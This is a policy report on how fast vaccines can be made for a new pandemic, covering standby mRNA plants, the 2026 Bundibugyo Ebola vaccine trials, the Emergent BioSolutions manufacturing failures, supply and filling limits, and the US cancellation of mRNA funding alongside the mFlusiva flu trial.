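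Other governments have also set targets. The European Vaccine Hub, which opened in Siena in July 2025 with up to €102 million of EU money, aims to go from genetic sequence to vaccine in less than four months, according to the European Commission's *European Vaccine Hub to enhance health preparedness across EU* (2025). The Commission did not specify whether the four months end with an authorised vaccine or with one ready for trials. The hub's plans cover early trials and studies that deliberately infect volunteers, but mention no large efficacy trials. South Korea is aiming for 200 days from the emergence of a new pathogen, according to Jhoo's *Preparing for next threat, Korea advances own mRNA vaccine* (2026). The South Korean drugmaker GC Biopharma applied in July 2026 to begin Phase 2 trials of an mRNA vaccine.

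These targets start from different events. Lucera (2026), CEPI's director of strategy, stressed in *From pandemic to preparedness* that the 100 days begin only when somebody has detected and characterised the threat. If a virus spreads unnoticed for two months, CEPI's count and Europe's leave out those months, while Korea's, taken literally, would include them.

### The outbreak of 2026

An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026, tested CEPI's response to a real outbreak. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus, and no approved vaccine against it existed. CEPI funded several candidates, including one from Moderna and a University of Oxford vaccine that uses the same carrier virus as the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine.

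Manufacturing went well. The Serum Institute of India, Oxford's partner, produced trial doses within two weeks of receiving the materials and had stockpiled 620,000 by the end of July. Oxford injected its first volunteer on 24 July. Moderna followed on 3 August (CEPI, 2026), 78 days after the declaration and four days after Health Canada (2026) authorised the trial. On day 100 both vaccines were still in Phase 1.

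The Oxford vaccine entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, day 197, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The trial offers vaccination to contacts of confirmed cases. Moderna's doses had reached the DRC and were due to join the trial shortly. By then, confirmed cases had passed 12,100, up from about 3,800 infections in early August. It was still unknown whether either vaccine protects people.

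The 620,000 doses had been ready for four months. A lack of evidence delayed the efficacy trial, so more factory space would not have brought it forward. CEPI had no substantial earlier data on Bundibugyo from its fast platforms and no way to measure an immune response quickly. Laboratories had blood samples from survivors but had to wait for agreements before moving them across borders. WHO's advisers had also wanted more animal data on the Oxford vaccine, according to Medicine Today's *Three new Ebola vaccines are being developed*.

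Moderna was slower to its first injection than in 2020, when it took 46 days from WHO's declaration, even though hundreds of millions of people had since received vaccines made with its platform. The most likely reason is that it had prepared for coronaviruses and not for this virus. An Ebola outbreak in a conflict zone is a harder setting than COVID-19 was, so it is a poor guide to how fast a rich country would move against a pandemic at home. The outbreak still shows that a ready platform can get a vaccine to people sooner. According to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *WHO moves to tackle Ebola spread, meets experts on treatments, vaccines*, WHO's experts thought a different candidate, based on another carrier virus, was the most promising, but expected it to need seven to nine months before trials. The two vaccines with working production lines reached people in less than three months.

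### Which steps standby capacity shortens

A plant that is kept ready for production can make the first trial batch sooner. The Serum Institute needed 16 days to produce doses of a Rift Valley fever vaccine in 2025. If Moderna had matched that in 2020, it would have saved 26 of its 343 days.

Producing vaccine "at risk", meaning before anyone knows whether it works, saves much more time. If the trial fails, the manufacturer throws the doses away. Several companies produced at risk in 2020, but they were building the capacity at the same time, so their stocks were small at authorisation. With plants already running, manufacturers could stockpile doses throughout the efficacy trial.

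Standby capacity also avoids much of the slow increase in production afterwards. If Moderna had delivered doses at its final 2021 rate from January, it would have supplied 195 million more by the end of March and about 380 million more over the year.

A standby factory doesn't shorten the search for a working antigen (the piece of the pathogen that the immune system learns to recognise). An efficacy trial also still needs enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, time between doses and time to watch for side effects. Extra manufacturing capacity speeds up trials only if a shortage of doses would otherwise delay the next phase. For example, CEPI is paying for larger trial batches of Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine during Phase 1, so that bigger trials can start as soon as the results look good.

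### From authorisation to a vaccinated country

A country of 330 million people would need 660 million doses to give everyone two, or about 20 kilograms of RNA at 30 micrograms per dose. One of the modelled 30-litre lines makes 1.1 billion such doses a year, about 90 million a month. The table shows how long production would take with one line or four, with and without Shafira and McDonnell's discount of 40 to 60 per cent, and if trials settle on a 100-microgram dose instead.

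| Lines | 30 micrograms, full output | 30 micrograms, realistic output | 100 micrograms, full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 12 to 18 months | 24 months |
| 4 | Just under 2 months | 3 to 4½ months | 6 months |

Quality tests also delay the first doses by four to five weeks. At the speeds Kis and Rizvi assumed, one filling line can put nearly 100 million doses a month into ten-dose vials, or half as many into five-dose vials. Four production lines would therefore need four filling lines for ten-dose vials or eight for five-dose vials.

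When production starts matters as much as the number of lines. If the four lines started at the same time as the efficacy trial, and the trial took 112 days, as Moderna's did, they could make and test all 660 million doses before the first result, provided they ran near full output. At the realistic rate, they would have made about 80 to 100 per cent of the doses by then, with the last month's output still in testing. If they started on the day of authorisation, the last person would wait several months longer for a dose.

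If production starts early and the vaccine fails, the money spent on doses is lost. At Kis and Rizvi's costs of 65 cents a dose for the active ingredient and 27 cents for filling, the 660 million doses would cost about $600 million. A government could limit the loss by holding the vaccine in bulk and filling it only after a good result, but the speed of the filling lines would then limit how quickly doses became available.

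### Shorter trials and shared data

Meeting the 100-day target depends on replacing a completed efficacy trial with something faster. The main candidate is an immune marker, usually a level of antibodies in the blood that correlates with protection. A trial can measure antibodies in a few hundred people within weeks, without waiting for participants to fall ill.

For diseases they know well, regulators already accept antibody levels as evidence that a vaccine protects. The threshold for flu is a level associated with roughly half the usual risk of infection. In April 2022 Britain authorised the French company Valneva's COVID-19 vaccine because it raised more antibodies than AstraZeneca's, which a large trial had already shown to be protective. In *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?*, Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, calls reliable markers of protection critical to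 shortening trials.

An immune marker can stand in for an efficacy trial only after someone has shown that it predicts protection. Valneva could compare antibody levels from its Covid-19 vaccine with those from AstraZeneca's because AstraZeneca's had already been through an efficacy trial. For a new virus, regulators would have to rely on data from a related virus, animal studies or people who had recovered, and antibodies that protect against one virus may not protect against a related one. Prototype vaccines help most if developers have tested them enough to learn what antibody level protects people, but few have done so. A sensible compromise is to authorise a vaccine on the basis of the marker while an efficacy trial continues, and to withdraw it if the trial results are poor.

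Data on safety and manufacturing carry over more easily. US law lets a company reuse them for a new product if the FDA has designated the underlying technology as a platform, which requires that it already be used in an approved medicine. This shortens the paperwork and some of the testing, but the reused data do not show that the new vaccine works.

The Omicron boosters of 2022 are the clearest example of reuse. CEPI cites Moderna's update, approved in nine weeks, as proof of what a platform can do. Those weeks ran from 30 June, when the FDA asked manufacturers to target the newest Omicron variants, to 31 August, when it authorised the booster. The FDA had no human data on that exact version, so it relied on animal tests, trials of a booster against an earlier Omicron variant, and the record of the original vaccine. But scientists had identified Omicron the previous November, and the winter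 wave had passed before the booster existed. Testing earlier versions and deciding which variant to target took up most of the nine months between Omicron's identification and the booster's authorisation.

### A fast platform with a weak vaccine

mRNA vaccines are not all equally effective, and CureVac's first COVID-19 vaccine is the main example. It used the same basic technology as Moderna's and entered trials in June 2020, three months after Moderna's. Final results from a trial of about 40,000 people in Europe and Latin America, reported in June 2021, showed 48 per cent protection against COVID-19 of any severity, compared with about 95 per cent reported for the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines. CureVac withdrew its application to the EMA that October. The European Union had arranged to buy up to 405 million doses.

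CureVac blamed new variants, and only one of the 124 infections sequenced by the interim analysis came from the original strain. But the other two mRNA vaccines held up much better against the variants of early 2021. Many outside scientists instead blamed CureVac's use of natural nucleotides, which they thought caused the side effects that kept the dose down to 12 micrograms. The trial could not separate the two explanations. If the dose was to blame, the same low dose that gave CureVac's candidate a theoretical output of 2.7 billion doses per line per year also contributed to its failure.

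There were early signs that CureVac's vaccine might be weaker than its rivals. In its first trial, the 12-microgram dose raised antibodies to about the level found in people who had recovered from COVID-19, while Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech reported levels well above that. But in 2020 nobody knew what level was enough to protect people, and laboratories measured antibodies in different ways. A regulator that had accepted the level found in recovered patients as its marker of protection would have approved the vaccine.

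A plant tied to one developer's vaccine is of little use if that vaccine fails, as CureVac's did, so a contract reserving capacity should let the government assign it to whichever vaccine succeeds. In 2021, some companies volunteered to help make competitors' vaccines. Merck, which had dropped its own COVID-19 candidates, agreed to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and Sanofi, whose protein vaccine was running late, helped produce Pfizer–BioNTech's. The National Academies doubt that such cooperation would become common outside a pandemic.

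## What has to be kept ready besides the building?

A contract that lets a government assign a plant to whichever vaccine succeeds is of little use if the plant cannot make that vaccine well. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a review of American standby factories by Congress's audit office, separates capacity from capability. Capacity means buildings and equipment, while capability means the skills, materials and quality systems that let a plant produce reliably at scale. Capability fades when a plant has no work, so a government cannot maintain it by buying capacity once.

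### What an idle plant loses

Regulators inspect medicine factories for compliance with good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally enforced quality rules for making medicines. The owner has to qualify each supplier and validate the equipment, which means proving in documented test runs that it gives the same result every time. A plant that already makes an approved product has done this and keeps doing it.

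Nobody seems to have measured how quickly an idle plant declines. Shafira and McDonnell found no systematic data even on how fast a working line can switch to another vaccine. The recovery times in the table are rough guides because they come from individual cases in the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly at plants making other kinds of vaccine.

| What the plant loses | When it goes | What recovery took in 2020–22 |
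|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | When they leave for busier employers | More than a year at Emergent's Baltimore plant, without full success |
| GMP compliance | When habits slip, though it may show only at the next inspection | A four-month stoppage at Emergent, which still failed foreign inspections after restarting |
| Validated equipment | When maintenance and test runs lapse | No published time; several test batches, each with weeks of laboratory checks |
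| Qualified suppliers | When regular orders stop | 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that one plant normally received within a week |
| In-date materials | On the expiry date | The same wait |
| An approved product made on site | When the last one ends or moves elsewhere | 6 months in Europe and 13 in the United States, from trial result to authorisation, for Novavax |

Novavax is an American company whose protein vaccine was about 90 per cent effective in a trial reported in June 2021. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024) reports that the company laid off 30 per cent of its workforce after another vaccine failed in 2016, and sold its only plant in 2019. It then had to rely on contractors in several countries, whose batches varied in yield and purity. Regulators eventually accepted the process that the Serum Institute of India had established.

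Skilled workers were scarce even for companies with money and a working process. Moderna's contractor Lonza expanded by adding identical production modules, which avoided the risk of redesigning the process for a larger scale. Lonza still could not find enough trained workers, and some European deliveries were late. Pfizer moved people from its own large skilled workforce onto the vaccine.

### Emergent BioSolutions

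The main test of state-funded standby capacity began in 2012. Vaccine for the 2009 flu pandemic had become widely available only after the virus had spread through the American population, so the US health department (HHS) paid three contractors to set up emergency sites. The contractors were Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, Texas A&M University, and the owner of a North Carolina flu vaccine plant that later belonged to CSL Seqirus. The contracts called for at least 50 million finished doses within four months of a flu pandemic. BARDA, which ran the programme, spent about $400 million to build and equip the sites and train workers. Emergent received $136.7 million of this and added $62 million of its own.

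BARDA expected other drug companies to give the sites work between emergencies, but few came. Some feared that the government would evict them in a crisis, and the sites had no record of making approved products. In 2018 an internal review found that two of the sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 per cent. Officials from BARDA and one site told GAO that keeping a facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. BARDA was spending about $4 million a year on orders for all three, or 2 to 4 per cent of the cost of keeping three sites ready. It avoided formally declaring the sites ready to serve clients because it would then have owed the sites fees that it could not pay.

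Federal agencies had found problems at Emergent's Bayview plant before the government awarded its pandemic contract. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes an FDA inspection in April 2020 that found untrained employees and poor safeguards against mix-ups. BARDA's analysis that month found "substantial evidence" that the plant was breaking GMP rules. On 24 May HHS nevertheless awarded Emergent a $628 million contract to support production of the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. The two companies then signed manufacturing deals with Emergent worth $174 million and $482 million. In June Emergent's head of manufacturing told a colleague that saying its quality group had room to improve was "a huge understatement".

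Emergent began producing AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July 2020, before it had corrected all the faults. In October and November it lost seven batches to microbial contamination. AstraZeneca sent staff to help, who partly blamed poor cleaning. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed tags marking a possible quality problem with two containers, then put them back that evening. In March Johnson & Johnson found traces of AstraZeneca's vaccine in a batch of its own, because workers had not decontaminated or handled waste properly. The government stopped production in April, and Emergent resumed in August, for Johnson & Johnson only.

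By the subcommittee's count, about 240 million doses' worth of vaccine failed before the stoppage, another 60 million expired in quarantine, and the FDA released about 180 million. After restarting, Emergent made another 225 million and lost them all, including 135 million that Johnson & Johnson had still been testing, according to the Select Subcommittee's press release of August 2022. About 525 million of 705 million doses were lost, or about three in four. By comparison, the Imperial College model of mRNA production uses a failure rate of one batch in twenty. European, Canadian and South African regulators also found the plant non-compliant in early 2022. By then Johnson & Johnson had roughly halved its 2021 production target of a billion doses.

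The two official inquiries give different prices for the pandemic contract, and neither explains the difference. House staff, citing HHS, reported that Emergent had received $330 million by the time the government ended the contract in November 2021. GAO, using BARDA's figures, lists $506 million for reserving the plant.

Emergent BioSolutions told Good Morning America that regulators had visited its facilities dozens of times and that it had invited the FDA to Bayview when no inspection was due. In its statement on the end of the contract, *Emergent and HHS Agree to End CIADM Arrangement*, the company called the 2012 programme a logical and innovative idea but criticised how the government had carried it out.

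GAO's findings partly support that criticism. The House report, written for two Democratic committee chairs, concentrates on the company and on the Trump administration's decision to hire it. GAO gave more weight to the years when the sites were idle, so that they had to build quality systems and train staff after the emergency had begun. The Texas site had also been idle, but GAO reports no problem there on the scale of Baltimore's contamination. BARDA's audits did find inconsistent records and departures from procedure at the Texas site's main subcontractor. Lack of work doesn't explain why Emergent's employees hid the tags, though it helps to explain why no site met the programme's emergency target.

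Bayview grew harmless carrier viruses in living cells rather than making mRNA, and the virus for one product got into a batch of the other. This accident is less likely in an mRNA plant, which uses a cell-free reaction and single-use equipment, but poor training, careless cleaning and dishonest records would do similar harm there. *Unpacking the mRNA Supply Chain* (de Jesus Lopes de Abreu, Mpande and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mRNA reaction is also sensitive to contamination, and that stray enzymes can break down the RNA.

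The cost of readiness also looks similar. At Kis and Rizvi's prices, an idle mRNA line with its full staff and monthly practice batches would cost about $50 million a year. That is within the range that officials gave GAO, although the plants differ. Potential clients were also right to fear eviction, since the government moved Novavax's trial production out of Bayview to make room for other vaccines, and in 2021 it moved AstraZeneca's out too. A company making routine mRNA products in a standby plant would face the same risk.

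### Ingredients and supplies

A supplier's failure can stop even a well-run plant. A vaccine factory may need about 9,000 materials from 300 suppliers in 30 countries, according to the National Academies' *Globally Resilient Supply Chains for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* (2022). Most are easy to replace, but more than 100 are critical components, such as filters and glass vials.

**Cap molecules and nucleotides.** *Synthetic Messenger RNA-Based Vaccines* (2021) identified cap molecules, nucleotides and enzymes as likely constraints on production, along with the RNA-making reaction. Vaccine companies bought all three from specialists such as TriLink and New England Biolabs, which had to expand. TriLink, which makes cap molecules, finished a new plant in San Diego in May 2023 with $39 million from BARDA. It can make more than 600 kilograms a year, over seven times what TriLink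 could make during the pandemic, according to a promotional article in Clinical Trials Arena.

If TriLink's new plant made only the cap molecule, it could supply 12 of the modelled 30-litre lines, enough for nearly 12 billion doses of 30 micrograms. The true figure is lower because the plant's 600 kilograms include nucleotides, which are also difficult to synthesise in bulk.

The expansion may help American factories more than others. In 2021 the United States restricted exports of vaccine ingredients, and King reports that a resulting shortage limited production of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine at Biological E in India. A plant that could also attach the cap with enzymes, as Moderna does, would depend less on one product, but regulators would probably want data on the changed process.

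**Enzymes** are temperature-sensitive, and few suppliers make them to GMP standards. Skerritt adds that they must contain nothing of animal origin, and that the main pharmacopoeias (the official books of drug standards) had no entries for several critical mRNA materials. Without an agreed standard, a manufacturer must do more work before it can switch suppliers.

**Lipids.** Lipid shortages slowed the vaccine rollout in early 2021. Two of the four lipids in Pfizer–BioNTech's vaccine, the phospholipid and cholesterol, are ordinary commercial products. The ionisable lipid and the one joined to polyethylene glycol are proprietary, according to *Lipid Nanoparticle Delivery Systems to Enable mRNA-Based Therapeutics* (2022). Making an ionisable lipid takes many chemical steps, and only a few sites worldwide were equipped to do it. Pfizer began making its own at Kalamazoo, Michigan. Pfizer also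 had no time to develop larger machines for mixing lipids with RNA, so it ran many small mixers side by side.

A plant with single-use equipment needs a new set of bags, tubing and filters for every batch. In 2021 COVAX opened a marketplace where manufacturers could exchange scarce supplies, starting with bioreactor bags, other single-use assemblies, cell culture media, lipids, vials and stoppers. An mRNA line needs all of these except the culture media, which only its supplier of DNA templates would use.

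Supply has improved for some items since then, but de Jesus Lopes de Abreu and colleagues still report that DNA templates and enzymes have few suppliers. They rank ingredients and the capacity to make nanoparticles as the most serious constraints on mRNA vaccines.

King suggests a strategic reserve of materials. A three-month stock would cover the longest delay in the table, 12 weeks. At Kis and Rizvi's prices, that stock would cost about $150 million for one line running at full speed, more than twice the $58 million they estimate for building the line. The cap molecule would account for about $50 million of this. If the materials kept for two years on average, replacing them would cost about $75 million a year, unless the plant used them up in routine production. Stocking only the few items that are both scarce and slow to make would be cheaper.

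### Filling

A smaller dose lets a production line make more doses from the same weight of RNA, but it doesn't speed up filling, which is limited by the number of vials. With 100-microgram doses, a 30-litre production line makes about 27 million doses a month, and one filling line using ten-dose vials could handle more than three times that. With 30-microgram doses, the production line makes about 90 million, which takes up nearly all of a filling line's time. At 5 micrograms, the dose of Japan's self-amplifying vaccine, it would make 550 million and need six filling lines.

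One interviewee told Shafira and McDonnell that filling is "often assumed sufficient, but in practice it can be a constraint". In a global CEPI survey, a quarter of manufacturers said they might run short of filling capacity.

Multidose vials are the quickest way to reduce the number of filling lines needed. At 30 micrograms a dose, a month's bulk from one production line would need nine filling lines for single-dose vials but one for multidose vials. At workshops held by COVAX's manufacturing experts in 2020, developers agreed to switch to multidose vials to save glass and filling time. The drawback is that clinic staff must use an opened vial within hours or discard what is left.

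A plant can make bulk vaccine months before it is put into vials if the bulk is frozen. Jomary lists equipment that can freeze bags of 100 to 500 litres at temperatures down to −80 °C. But filling 660 million doses, two for everyone in the United States, would still take four lines about seven weeks, even with ten-dose vials. A government that plans to hold bulk therefore needs to reserve filling capacity too. Frozen bulk also expires. At Bayview, 60 million AstraZeneca doses expired within two years.

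### Measuring readiness

Governments cannot easily tell from published figures how ready a plant is. Shafira and McDonnell reviewed 17 studies of vaccine manufacturing and found that authors used "capacity" to mean yearly output, emergency output, filling, or the ability to switch products, often without defining it. Many figures come from one-off surveys, and a manufacturer may exaggerate its capacity to attract customers. Even careful estimates depend heavily on assumptions. One estimate put the world's emergency capacity for flu vaccine in 2019 at 8.3 billion doses in the best case and 4.1 billion in a moderate case.

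One proposal is to track a minimum set of common measures for each type of vaccine. These would include bulk capacity and how much of it is in use, filling speed and shifts, stocks of key inputs, the time needed to switch products, and realistic output in normal times and in a surge. Under the same proposal, planners would also simulate shortages and other disruptions, much as bank regulators run stress tests.

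Inspections are necessary but not enough. BARDA officials told GAO that they struggled to judge a site's abilities when it was making nothing. Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, said "shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's experience would be enough. Inspections found the faults at Emergent's Bayview plant, but Robert Kadlec, the official responsible for BARDA, told House investigators that nobody had informed him of the findings before the government awarded the contract. The results of any test therefore have to reach somebody who can withhold payment.

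A more direct test would be to send the plant an unfamiliar sequence without notice and measure how long its quality staff take to release the first batch. Given the usual production and testing times, a good result would be about five weeks from when the DNA template is ready. Any further delay would suggest that staff, materials or paperwork were missing.

One batch is too few to show that a plant is reliable. Emergent lost a third of its commercial AstraZeneca batches between July 2020 and April 2021. If failures are independent, a plant with that record has a two-in-three chance of passing a one-batch test but only a 13 per cent chance of making five good batches in a row. A plant that loses one batch in twenty would have a 77 per cent chance of making five in a row. At Kis and Rizvi's prices, the five batches would cost about $8 million in ingredients and supplies. An audited month at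 full output would show more, including whether the filling lines can keep up, but it would cost much more unless somebody bought the vaccine.

The yearly COVID-19 vaccine update is the closest thing to a regular exercise, but manufacturers prepare for it in advance and carry it out in plants already making the vaccine. The Serum Institute's 16-day run in 2025 is a poor guide to what an idle standby plant could do, because the institute is one of the world's largest vaccine makers. BARDA now plans to rely more on large companies whose commercial work keeps their staff in practice. Officials at one of the 2012 sites warned GAO that the new arrangement could become an "on-paper" exercise without regular orders.

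## Is mRNA the right vaccine technology to hold in reserve?

Trained staff and stocked materials help only if the plant's technology works against the next pathogen. In August 2025 the US government stopped funding new mRNA vaccine projects, arguing that these vaccines protect poorly against COVID-19 and flu. A year later its regulator approved an mRNA flu vaccine that had outperformed a conventional one in a large trial.

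### The case for mRNA

The main argument for mRNA is speed. Makers of conventional flu vaccine have to grow virus in eggs or cell cultures, which can take months, while developers can design an mRNA vaccine within hours or days of getting a genetic sequence, according to CEPI (2025). Bird flu could also kill the hens that lay the eggs. Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, estimated in CIDRAP's *HHS scraps further work on life-saving mRNA vaccine platform* that egg-based factories would take 14 months to make enough vaccine for 2 billion people, while mRNA factories could cover all 8 billion within a year.

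The figure for eggs looks about right. At two doses each, 2 billion people need 4 billion doses, close to the moderate estimate of the world's emergency flu vaccine capacity in 2019. The mRNA figure is a projection. Two doses for everyone would be 16 billion, while Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna together delivered about 3.4 billion in 2021. About 15 of the modelled 30-litre lines could make 16 billion doses at 30 micrograms each, so the obstacles would be ingredients, filling and trials rather than reactors.

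mRNA also suits a buyer who does not know what the next disease will be, because one small plant can make many different vaccines and costs little to keep idle. But mRNA does not always come first. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, Oxford's carrier-virus vaccine stayed ahead of Moderna's.

### The objections

The protection mRNA vaccines give against infection fades. In the six-month follow-up of the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, efficacy against COVID-19 fell from 96 per cent in the first two months to 84 per cent after the fourth month. That was before Omicron, which infected vaccinated people easily. Moderna's vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection, started at about 84 per cent efficacy and averaged about 50 per cent over 19 months. GSK's protein vaccine against RSV averaged about 67 per cent over a similar period. The comparison is rough because the two trials defined cases differently, but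 it does not favour mRNA. If a vaccine slows transmission only briefly, people who can't be vaccinated are left exposed.

mRNA vaccines cause side effects more often than older vaccines do. In the trial of Moderna's flu vaccine, 5.5 per cent of recipients had a severe short-term reaction such as fatigue or muscle pain, compared with 0.9 per cent of those who got a standard flu vaccine. The most serious established risk is myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), which mainly affects young men in the week after a dose. The FDA's 2025 label warning gives about 8 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) per million doses in people under 65, and about 27 per million in males aged 12 to 24. Rates after the second dose in 2021 were higher. The risk is plainly worth taking against a virus that often kills young adults, but the decision is much closer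 if the virus rarely harms them.

mRNA vaccines are also harder to store. Pfizer–BioNTech's first vaccine needed freezers at −60 °C or colder, although the later version keeps for ten weeks in an ordinary refrigerator. AstraZeneca's vaccine kept for six months in a refrigerator. This difference may determine whether a clinic without reliable electricity can vaccinate at all.

mRNA vaccines have also been expensive to buy. In December 2020 a Belgian minister briefly published the prices the European Union had agreed to pay, which were €12 a dose for Pfizer–BioNTech's vaccine and €1.78 for AstraZeneca's. AstraZeneca had promised to make no profit during the pandemic. Kis and Rizvi's model puts the cost of making and filling a 30-microgram dose below $1, so manufacturing explains only a small part of the gap. A government could therefore negotiate the price of emergency doses when it reserves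 the capacity, before it is desperate.

Public distrust may be the objection to mRNA vaccines that is hardest to answer with engineering. One infectious disease specialist who rated Moderna's flu trial for clinicians doubted that the public would accept the vaccine even with good results. Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle for Moderna’s potential blockbuster flu*, also lists scepticism about mRNA among the limits on sales. But uptake depends heavily on how much people fear the disease. About four in five Americans took at least one COVID-19 vaccine dose during the emergency, while fewer than one adult in four took the 2024–25 update. Low routine uptake is therefore a poor predictor of uptake in a severe pandemic, though distrust may have spread since 2021.

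### The American cancellations

On 5 August 2025 HHS announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, a decision affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that "the data show these vaccines fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections", according to HHS. He promised to move the money to technologies he described as safer, broader and able to keep working as viruses mutate.

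The department's own list is more mixed than the 22 cancelled contracts described in press reports. The department ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from three other contracts, and turned down proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and others. It allowed some late-stage work to finish, including work by Arcturus, which developed the self-amplifying COVID-19 vaccine that Japan approved in 2023. BARDA would start no new mRNA projects, but uses of mRNA elsewhere in the department could continue.

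The largest single loss had come earlier, in late May 2025, when HHS cancelled Moderna's entire award to develop a vaccine against H5 bird flu. BioSpace puts the award at $760 million. HHS had given Moderna the first $176 million in July 2024 because the country's pandemic flu capacity relied on older methods, according to CIDRAP's *HHS awards Moderna $176 million to develop mRNA H5 avian flu vaccine*. It added about $590 million in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Dawn O'Connell, then the official in charge of preparedness, said mRNA would "complement existing vaccine technology", as Fortune reported.

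By then HHS had announced its preferred programme, Generation Gold Standard, which began on 1 May 2025 with a budget of $500 million, paid through BARDA. It uses whole viruses that are grown and then killed with the chemical beta-propiolactone, which leaves most of the virus's structure intact. The immune system can learn to recognise many parts of the virus instead of one protein, which might give broader protection. One candidate, BPL-1357, comes in a nasal form intended to block transmission, according to HHS (2025). The department planned to begin trials of universal flu vaccines in 2026 and aimed for FDA approval by 2029.

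A nasal vaccine that stopped transmission would fill a gap left by current vaccines, including mRNA vaccines, but the evidence for one was thin when the department committed the money. BPL-1357's first trial had 45 participants, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. European Medical Journal's *US unveils new universal vaccine platform* cites a CBS News report that the programme had skipped the usual scientific review at the National Institutes of Health and BARDA.

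Scientists criticized both the cancellations and the replacement. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, acknowledged that mRNA was imperfect but said the decision set vaccine science back by a decade. Jake Scott, an infectious disease physician at Stanford, responded to Kennedy's central claim by arguing that no vaccine against flu, RSV or COVID-19 has ever blocked all infections, and that the purpose of these vaccines is to prevent severe disease. Chris Meekins, a former HHS preparedness official, called the technology's speed a national security asset that could deter other countries from using biological weapons.

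Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist at Baylor College of Medicine, objected to whole-virus vaccines because nobody can predict which viruses will grow well in eggs or cells. He also recalled that a killed RSV vaccine in the 1960s made the disease worse in children who later caught it, and two died. His other example was a 1976 swine flu vaccine that caused extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis.

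Hotez's point about growth is stronger than the historical cases, because a standby plant has to work with a virus that nobody has seen before. The 1960s vaccine used formalin, a different chemical. mRNA had a similar setback in 2024, when Moderna stopped testing an mRNA RSV vaccine in infants after more vaccinated babies than placebo recipients became severely ill. The extra risk in 1976 was about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, the same order of magnitude as myocarditis after an mRNA vaccine. Killed whole-virus vaccines also have a long record of success against polio, rabies and hepatitis A.

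US policy both hindered and helped mRNA vaccines in 2026. Early in the year, the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, mFlusiva, because the company had compared it with a standard-dose vaccine instead of the high-dose kind that health officials prefer for people over 65. The agency reversed its decision a week later after an outcry from infectious disease experts, according to CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*, and approved the vaccine in August. The approval lets Moderna sell the vaccine but does not restore any of its BARDA funding. European regulators approved Moderna's combined flu and COVID-19 vaccine in 2026, according to Bastian (2026), in *The Race For Combined Flu-Covid Vaccine & NextGen Vax News*.

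### Protection against severe COVID-19

Kennedy was right that mRNA vaccines are weak at preventing respiratory infection for long, but the evidence on severe disease is much more favourable. Of the 31 severe cases in the Pfizer–BioNTech trial's six-month follow-up, 30 were in the placebo group. Scott cited federal data showing that 53 times as many unvaccinated as vaccinated Americans died of COVID-19 in 2021. That ratio may exaggerate the effect, since the vaccinated differed from the unvaccinated in age, health and behaviour, and few people had received a vaccine in the first weeks of the year. The trial does not have this problem because it assigned people to vaccine or placebo at random.

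Defenders of mRNA have also overstated their evidence. Syra Madad's article for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, credits mRNA vaccines with preventing 20 million deaths in their first year. That estimate comes from a study that counted every COVID-19 vaccine, including AstraZeneca's and the Chinese whole-virus vaccines. The study is good evidence for vaccinating quickly and for having several technologies available.

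In 2026 *The Lancet* published a broad review of mRNA vaccines by Anna Blakney of the University of British Columbia and colleagues, covering studies from 2000 to the end of 2025. According to Gavi's *mRNA vaccines safe and effective, confirms Lancet review*, the researchers concluded that serious side effects were rare and substantially outweighed by protection against severe disease, hospital admission and death. They also found that the injected mRNA stays mostly near the injection site, breaks down, and does not enter the cell nucleus, where DNA is. Blakney's laboratory develops RNA vaccines, so she has an interest in the result, but larger independent studies have reached similar conclusions. French researchers who followed some 28 million adults under 60 for almost four years found no increase in deaths after mRNA vaccination. The vaccinated group's death rate from all causes was about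 25 per cent lower, no doubt partly because healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated.

### The mFlusiva trial

The best test of Kennedy's claim about flu is a direct comparison. Moderna ran one in the 2024–25 flu season with 40,805 adults aged 50 or over in 11 countries. Half received mFlusiva, which contains 12.5 micrograms of mRNA for each of three flu strains, and half received a standard-dose vaccine made from killed virus. *Efficacy and Safety of an mRNA Seasonal Influenza Vaccine in Adults* (Leroux-Roels, Huang and Ferguson, 2026) reports laboratory-confirmed flu-like illness in 411 people in the mRNA group and 557 in the other. After adjustment for age and earlier vaccination, the rate of illness was 26.6 per cent lower in the mRNA group, with a plausible range of 17 to 35 per cent.

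mFlusiva's relative efficacy of 26.6 per cent means that it would prevent about a quarter of the flu cases that occur despite the standard vaccine, not that it protects only a quarter of the people who take it. If the standard vaccine prevents 40 per cent of cases, 60 of every 100 remain. Cutting those by 26.6 per cent leaves 44, so mFlusiva would prevent about 56 per cent.

In absolute terms the gain was small, because few people catch flu in one season. For every 137 people vaccinated, the mRNA group had about one fewer case of flu and about six additional severe short-term reactions. In a pandemic, a much larger share of the population would fall ill, so the benefit would be many times greater, while the reactions would be no more common.

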